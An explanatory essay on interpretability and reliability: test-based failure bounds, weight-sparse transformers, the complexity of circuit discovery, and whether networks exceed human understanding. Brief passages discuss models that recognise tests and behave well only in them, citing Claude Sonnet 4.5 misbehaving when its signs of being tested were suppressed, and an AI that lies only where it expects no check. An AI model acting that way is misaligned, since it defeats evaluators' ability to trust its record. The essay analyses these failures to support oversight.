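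### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues think such regularities are the beginnings of a science they call learning mechanics. It would describe training through aggregate quantities like the loss, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They point out that many physical laws, such as Kepler's and Ohm's, started as patterns in measurements that people explained only later.

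One of their examples concerns how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. The one-weight model from the first section shows why this matters. Its loss, (2w − 6)², has a curvature (second derivative) of 8 everywhere, so each training step with learning rate η multiplies the weight's distance from its ideal value, 3, by 1 − 8η. When η is 0.05, the factor is 0.6 and the weight approaches 3. When η is 0.25, the factor is −1 and the weight jumps back and forth between 1 and 5 forever. Any higher rate moves the weight further from 3 with every step. In general, training of this simple kind is stable only while the curvature stays below 2/η.

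In a real network, the curvature changes as the weights move. Researchers trained several architectures using all the training data at every step, and tracked the curvature in the steepest direction. It rose to about 2/η and hovered there, close to the point where the simple model would break down. It stays there because, once the weights start to overshoot, the oscillations push them toward flatter regions, which brings the curvature back down. Researchers don't yet have a quantitative explanation of why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

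A law like this holds for networks that do different things because it doesn't depend on what they have learned. Simon and colleagues therefore expect learning mechanics to complement mechanistic interpretability, the study of features and circuits, as physics complements biology. Learning mechanics could eventually help explain why training tends to produce certain kinds of structure, but someone would still have to find out what a particular circuit does. It also offers less to people who want assurance, because its practitioners prefer accurate predictions of the average case to strict bounds on the worst case.

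### What a clean test record shows

A compact proof would cover inputs that nobody has tried, but researchers have useful ones only for tiny networks. Developers of large models rely mostly on tests. Statistical methods can use test results to bound the failure rate without any knowledge of the mechanism.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the simplest case to surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications. If nothing has gone wrong in n cases, the upper 95% limit on the risk is about 3/n. This formula, known as the rule of three, works for n above 30.

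A model that fails with probability p on each input passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ for small p. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, which is where the 3 in the bound comes from. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%, because a model that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

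The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. If people ask the model a billion questions, the bound allows up to 300,000 failures. That may be acceptable if the failures are spelling mistakes, but not if each one means that an agent deletes a company's records.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems need far stronger bounds. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight-control software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the software would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it failed. Waiting for the first failure would take more than a million years with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. By the rule of three, testers would need three times as many hours without a failure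 to establish the limit.

They also considered two ways around this. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was fixed and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

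Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make the same mistakes. In a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Language models trained on similar text may also share mistakes, which is a risk when developers use one model to check another.

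Some of the argument depends on the kind of system. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for software that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly, and Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that a useful estimate is possible in at least one meaningful case. Language models are also easy to copy, and a million copies running in parallel would cut the million years to about one. But as Butler and Finelli note, someone has to decide whether each answer was right, which is harder for a long piece of research than for the angle of a wing flap.

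### When tests differ from use

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent and that the probability of failure stays constant, according to O'Reilly's textbook summary, *Case Summary*. Littlewood and Wright describe how software testers try to meet such conditions by generating test cases with the same statistical properties as real use. If safety-critical software fails on one, they remove the fault and start a new test. Both steps are difficult with a language model. Developers usually remove a fault by training the model further, which can change its behavior elsewhere, so the earlier clean results may no longer apply.

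Nobody can sample next year's questions either. If 1% of what users ask is of a kind that didn't occur in the 10,000 tests, then in the worst case the model fails on all of it, and the bound on the overall failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 1.03%. Attackers make this worse because they look for such inputs. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure probability in their analysis and remarked that a changing one would require more testing.

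A clean test record is weaker evidence if the model can tell tests from real use. Suppose it recognizes nine out of ten of 10,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1,000 provide evidence about its behavior in use, so the bound is 3/1,000 instead of 3/10,000. If the model recognizes every test, a clean record gives no bound at all, however long it is. Testers usually don't know how many tests the model recognizes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect record in Anthropic's tests of misaligned behavior, but it sometimes misbehaved when researchers suppressed its internal signs of being tested.

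Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options for life-critical software: accept a weaker requirement or give up on proving reliability by experiment. When engineers can't test a system well enough and can't explain it, they can sometimes build a different one that they can explain.

### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained the models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so training can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

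They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code, and removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, which is evidence that the model uses it.

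One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. It has 12 nodes (neurons and similar units) and nine connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The neurons and attention channels involved have 41 connections in all, so they probably have other functions too.

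Another circuit counts brackets to track whether the current position in the text is inside a list or a list within a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so two open brackets give an average of 0.2 in ten words but only 0.02 in 100 words. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would lose count in long lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. They derived this prediction from how the circuit works, which a table of test results can't show.

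With the total number of weights held fixed, setting more of them to zero makes a model's circuits simpler but its performance worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and performs better, but Gao and colleagues call their models extremely inefficient to train and run, and doubt that such models will ever match the best ordinary ones. They also couldn't keep the models legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) said this was still a challenge. Even the small circuits took about a day's work each, and Gao's team picked three that looked simple.

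Later work has made these networks more useful for research, if not yet for practical tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the surviving weights individually, far more than in ordinary models. Korznikov and colleagues limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. In their main model, only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer are active at any moment. Given a short description of a neuron, another AI model could pick out the texts that activate it with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The ordinary model reached that loss with only an eighth as many neurons. By their formula, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as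 wide offsets this. These increases are modest, but they may be different for models that do more than write children's stories.

Because researchers know which neurons matter in this model, they can also use it to check their tools. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well two methods recovered one layer's neurons, scoring the average match on a scale where 1 is perfect. A transcoder, related to the tool that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace addition, scored 0.71, and a sparse autoencoder scored 0.47. The team also trained a smaller, ordinary layer to imitate the sparse one, and each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the original neurons. Compressing a layer can therefore produce superposition, although an ordinary network may not start with such distinct features.

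None of this directly explains the models that people already use. In a first attempt to connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. Researchers could then study a behavior in the sparse model and test the explanation on the ordinary one. The results are preliminary, and any errors in the translation would carry over into the explanation.

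## Could some networks be beyond human understanding?

Language models that researchers train to be legible still do worse than ordinary ones, so people will probably keep relying on networks that nobody can fully explain. Some of these networks might even be beyond human understanding. That could mean three different things:

- An explanation exists, but it would take too much work to find.
- The explanation is too long for anyone to grasp.
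- The explanation depends on concepts that people lack and perhaps can't learn.

Faster computers might help researchers find an explanation, but they wouldn't make it shorter or teach anyone a new concept.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that may seem to rule out understanding programs in general. It covers properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever prints the number 7. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has it.

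The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect detector for programs that print 7. To learn whether a program P stops, they could write a new program that runs P with its printing turned off and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 if and only if P stops, so the detector would do what Turing proved impossible.

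But Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that works for all programs, and people often prove things about single ones. A fixed network with a limited input also stops after a set number of calculations and has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all, as with the 12,769 sums in clock arithmetic. The theorem would apply to agents that can run forever and store unlimited notes, though people might still understand a particular one.

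A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 words, so the obstacle to trying them all is the amount of work. Computer scientists study how much work a procedure takes separately from whether a procedure exists at all.

### How much work an explanation takes

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied how hard it is to tell whether any input within a given range makes a network of rectifiers produce a forbidden output. A rectifier is a simple neuron that passes its sum along when it is on and replaces a negative sum with zero when it is off. For any fixed on-off pattern, the network reduces to linear equations that a computer can check quickly, but 300 rectifiers have 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

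Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The team still proved several safety properties of networks that advised drones on how to avoid other aircraft, each with 300 rectifiers. Their program could rule out most of the patterns without trying them, though some of the checks took many hours.

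Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about circuits. They studied networks made only of layers of neurons, which are also a main component of language models. In the table, "easy" means the work grows at a manageable rate as the network gets larger.

| What a researcher wants to find | Difficulty |
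|---|---|
| Neurons that respond to one group of inputs and not to another | Easy |
| A circuit, no larger than a set size, that gives the network's answer to one input by itself | NP-complete |
| A circuit of that size that does so for every possible input | Harder still |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer to one input | NP-complete |
| A circuit of any size that gives the answer to one input, and one neuron it can't do without | Easy |

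Using networks with few layers doesn't make the hard problems easy, and neither does settling for a circuit guaranteed to be nearly the smallest.

The last problem in the table is easy because researchers can delete neurons one at a time until the answer changes. The circuit that remained just before the final deletion still works, and it needs the neuron they deleted last. For a network with 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 runs, even though there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets of neurons. But the circuit may contain hundreds of neurons that it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular automatic method for finding circuits in effect solves this easier problem. That would explain why its circuits often include unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

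*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes another fast method. Its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model, so examining twice as many places takes about four times as long. If the usual assumptions about NP-complete problems are right, no method that fast can find the smallest circuit every time.

These worst-case results imply that any fast method will fail on some networks, but not that training tends to produce such networks. Programs routinely solve large NP-complete problems in scheduling and chip design because practical cases have structure the programs can use. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have helpful structure too, but they think the evidence so far is against it, since current methods often give conflicting results or find circuits that don't match the network.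 That evidence is hard to interpret, because the methods might just be poor.

Researchers also don't always need the smallest circuit. Nanda and colleagues explained the clock-arithmetic network by recognizing trigonometry in its activations, not by searching through subsets of neurons. The right idea lets a researcher skip most of the search, but someone has to think of it first. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a search that starts from a known algorithm can't find one nobody specified beforehand.

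### From compressible to understandable

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect that successful networks contain something to explain. A network generalizes if it does well on examples outside its training data. It can't do this just by storing the training examples, so it must have learned some pattern that old and new examples share. A network trained on random answers can memorize them, but there is no pattern for it to learn.

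Structure can be defined as compressibility. An equation and the starting conditions can replace a very long table of a pendulum's position at every moment. The answers to all the sums in clock arithmetic take about 87,000 bits to store, but the rule that produces them fits in one sentence. Understanding often works like this, because someone who knows the rule can reproduce the old answers and predict new ones.

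However, a compressed description can still be far too long. A description a thousand times shorter than a model with a trillion weights would contain a billion numbers. At 400 numbers to a page, it would fill 2.5 million pages.

Compression can also make a description harder to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original. A perfectly compressed file would look like random noise, because any pattern left in it would allow further compression. Questions about Efe and colleagues' compressed netlists were easier to answer, but those netlists were written in the kind of code people use.

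Even a very short rule can have consequences that nobody can foresee. One example is to halve a whole number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add one, and then repeat with the result. The sequence that starts at 26 reaches 1 in ten steps, but the one that starts at 27 takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The rule is easy to remember, but it fails De Regt's test of intelligibility because people can't see what will happen without doing the calculation.

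### A heap of special cases

Some abilities may have no short explanation. A single rule gives the past tense of most English verbs, but people have to learn "went" and "bought" separately, and no rule gives the capital of Australia. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models sometimes rely on memorized answers or "bags of faulty heuristics". A large collection of heuristics can still generalize, because each one covers many cases that weren't in the training data. So a network that generalizes doesn't necessarily use one neat algorithm.

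People can understand some large collections of facts or rules well enough to use them. Hardly anyone could memorize a dictionary, but anyone can look up a word because the entries mostly don't depend on one another. Researchers could study a network with 1,000 rules of thumb in the same way, one rule at a time, if each rule handled its own cases. But if any two rules could affect each other, they would have 499,500 pairs to check, and many more groups of three. They might explain thousands of individual behaviors and still not know what the network does when several rules conflict.

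The length of an explanation also depends on how exact it has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. A sentence about training data explains why a model can write Portuguese, but explaining why it chose one word over another might take a book. Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, in which researchers combine several partial explanations made for different purposes. A network could then be simple enough to steer but too complicated for people to guarantee its behavior.

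### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the hope that people can understand networks as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In the strong version, people can understand everything important to the behavior of an intelligence whose knowledge falls within some class of complexity. In the weak version, they can understand most of the important behavior. In both, people have plenty of time, good explanations and memory aids. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true, and nobody can test it yet because they leave the class of complexity for others to define.

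One argument that people could understand any network rests on a comparison with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps people can likewise understand any explanation that another intelligence can. But simulating something is different from understanding it. A person with pencil and paper could simulate a language model by doing about one multiplication per weight for each word. For a model with a billion weights, at one multiplication a second, the person would need about 32 years to produce a single word, and still wouldn't know why the model produced that word.

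The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect a model's behavior but which people can't understand, however good the explanation. The best way to look for alien concepts is to try to teach people concepts taken from a network.

### Teaching grandmasters

AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, and it plays better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that strong players didn't already have:

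1. They searched its activations for directions that distinguish the moves it planned from alternatives it had considered.
2. They kept a direction only if another AI agent could learn from examples of it.
3. They also required it to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from games between people.
4. They chose positions that strongly showed each remaining concept and used them as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the right answer.

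Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title the following year. Each first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words.

| Grandmaster | Right before studying | Right afterward |
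|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The grandmasters got 13 of 52 puzzles right before and 24 of 52 afterward. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then moves the bishop back to a better square. The pawn's advance weakens the cover around the enemy king, which later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea in chess, but using it to prepare a slow queen sacrifice seems to be new. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly because it gives less weight to keeping valuable pieces and more to space and activity.

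The experiment is encouraging, but it was small. The fourth grandmaster improved by just one puzzle. The experiment had no comparison group that practiced without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, and the later puzzles may have been easier. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about gaining space, then rejected it in a later puzzle on the same concept. But the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

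The method also can't show that alien concepts are rare, because the team considered only concepts that correspond to simple directions and discarded those that the other AI agent couldn't learn. The grandmasters saw only four worked examples of each concept, so their failures don't show that any concept was beyond them. A better test would look for concepts that AI agents learn easily but people don't, even after long teaching.

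### Physics that no physicist can follow

Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that he calls this the "dystopia of future science". He finds it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. In an example from Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht*, an AI model found a better design for a gravitational-wave detector, but nobody could say why it works.

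Such cases don't yet show that people lack a concept. The networks that multiply also seemed to have no simple pattern until someone relabeled the numbers. Krenn was more hopeful in *The sounds of science* (2019), where he and his coauthors wrote that studying computer-designed solutions can reveal surprising connections.

Some of the difficulty may also come from researchers' choice of methods. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that AI for physics increasingly favors black-box methods, often over simpler solutions and deeper understanding. If so, physicists could avoid some of Krenn's dystopia by having their programs search for simpler answers, even slightly worse ones.

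The method used with the grandmasters may not work for physicists. Newsroom America notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Physicists also have to explain their methods to each other, whereas a grandmaster can play well without being able to explain a move.

### Understanding shared by a group

A group might understand an explanation that is too long for one person. The philosopher John Hardwig discussed a similar problem about knowledge in his 1985 article "Epistemic Dependence". One of his examples was a physics paper on the lifetimes of certain particles, which had 99 authors and reported work too large and specialized for any one of them to have done alone. Hardwig argued that either a person can know something when other people hold the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows the result.

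Understanding is harder to share than knowledge. A driver can learn from an engineer that a bridge is safe without understanding the bridge. But a team of engineers can predict how the bridge will behave, repair it and build another, even if no single member could. By the tests of ability in the second section, the team understands the bridge.

This works because people can divide a bridge or a chip into parts and summarize each part for colleagues working on the others. A thousand researchers could divide up a network the same way if its parts interacted weakly. If they interact strongly, each researcher's summary would have to be almost as long as the explanation itself.

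### Relying on an AI's explanation

An AI could also pass the tests of understanding. AI agents already describe neurons and look for hidden objectives in models, and other models translate activations into English. When people can follow the results, these tools only make explanations easier to find. Krenn hopes that tools, perhaps based on AI, will also break long solutions into manageable pieces.

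People who can't follow the results are in the position that Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare to consulting an oracle. They can't judge what the AI says by its content, so they need other reasons to believe it, such as the AI's track record or how it was made. Hardwig thought people could rationally rely on an expert whose evidence they couldn't assess, if they had good reason to think the expert had good reasons.

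A machine-checked proof would be the best reason to trust a claim about a network that people can't understand. According to the four-color theorem, four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no neighboring regions match. The 1976 proof used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, too many to check comfortably by hand. Georges Gonthier later wrote a complete version for a proof checker, a program whose core is small enough for people to inspect. Readers have to understand the theorem and trust the checker, but they don't have to follow every case. An AI could write a similar proof about a network if someone could state exactly what to prove, but nobody has stated "this model won't deceive its users" that precisely.

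Without a proof, a person who can't follow the whole explanation would need several things:

- **Predictions about cases that someone else chose.** The AI should commit to them before anyone runs the network, and they should include rare and hostile inputs.
- **Steps that people can check separately.** If 5% of the steps are wrong, checking 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. But this would probably miss a single bad step among a million, so it helps only if one mistake can't ruin the explanation.
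- **A second opinion from a different kind of system.** Agreement between similar models is weaker evidence, because they may share mistakes.
- **Some reason to think the AI is being honest.** A good record on easy questions isn't enough, because a dishonest AI could answer those truthfully and lie only where it expects nobody to check.

People should choose which steps of an AI's explanation to check only after it has given the whole explanation, so that it can't predict where a lie would go unchecked.
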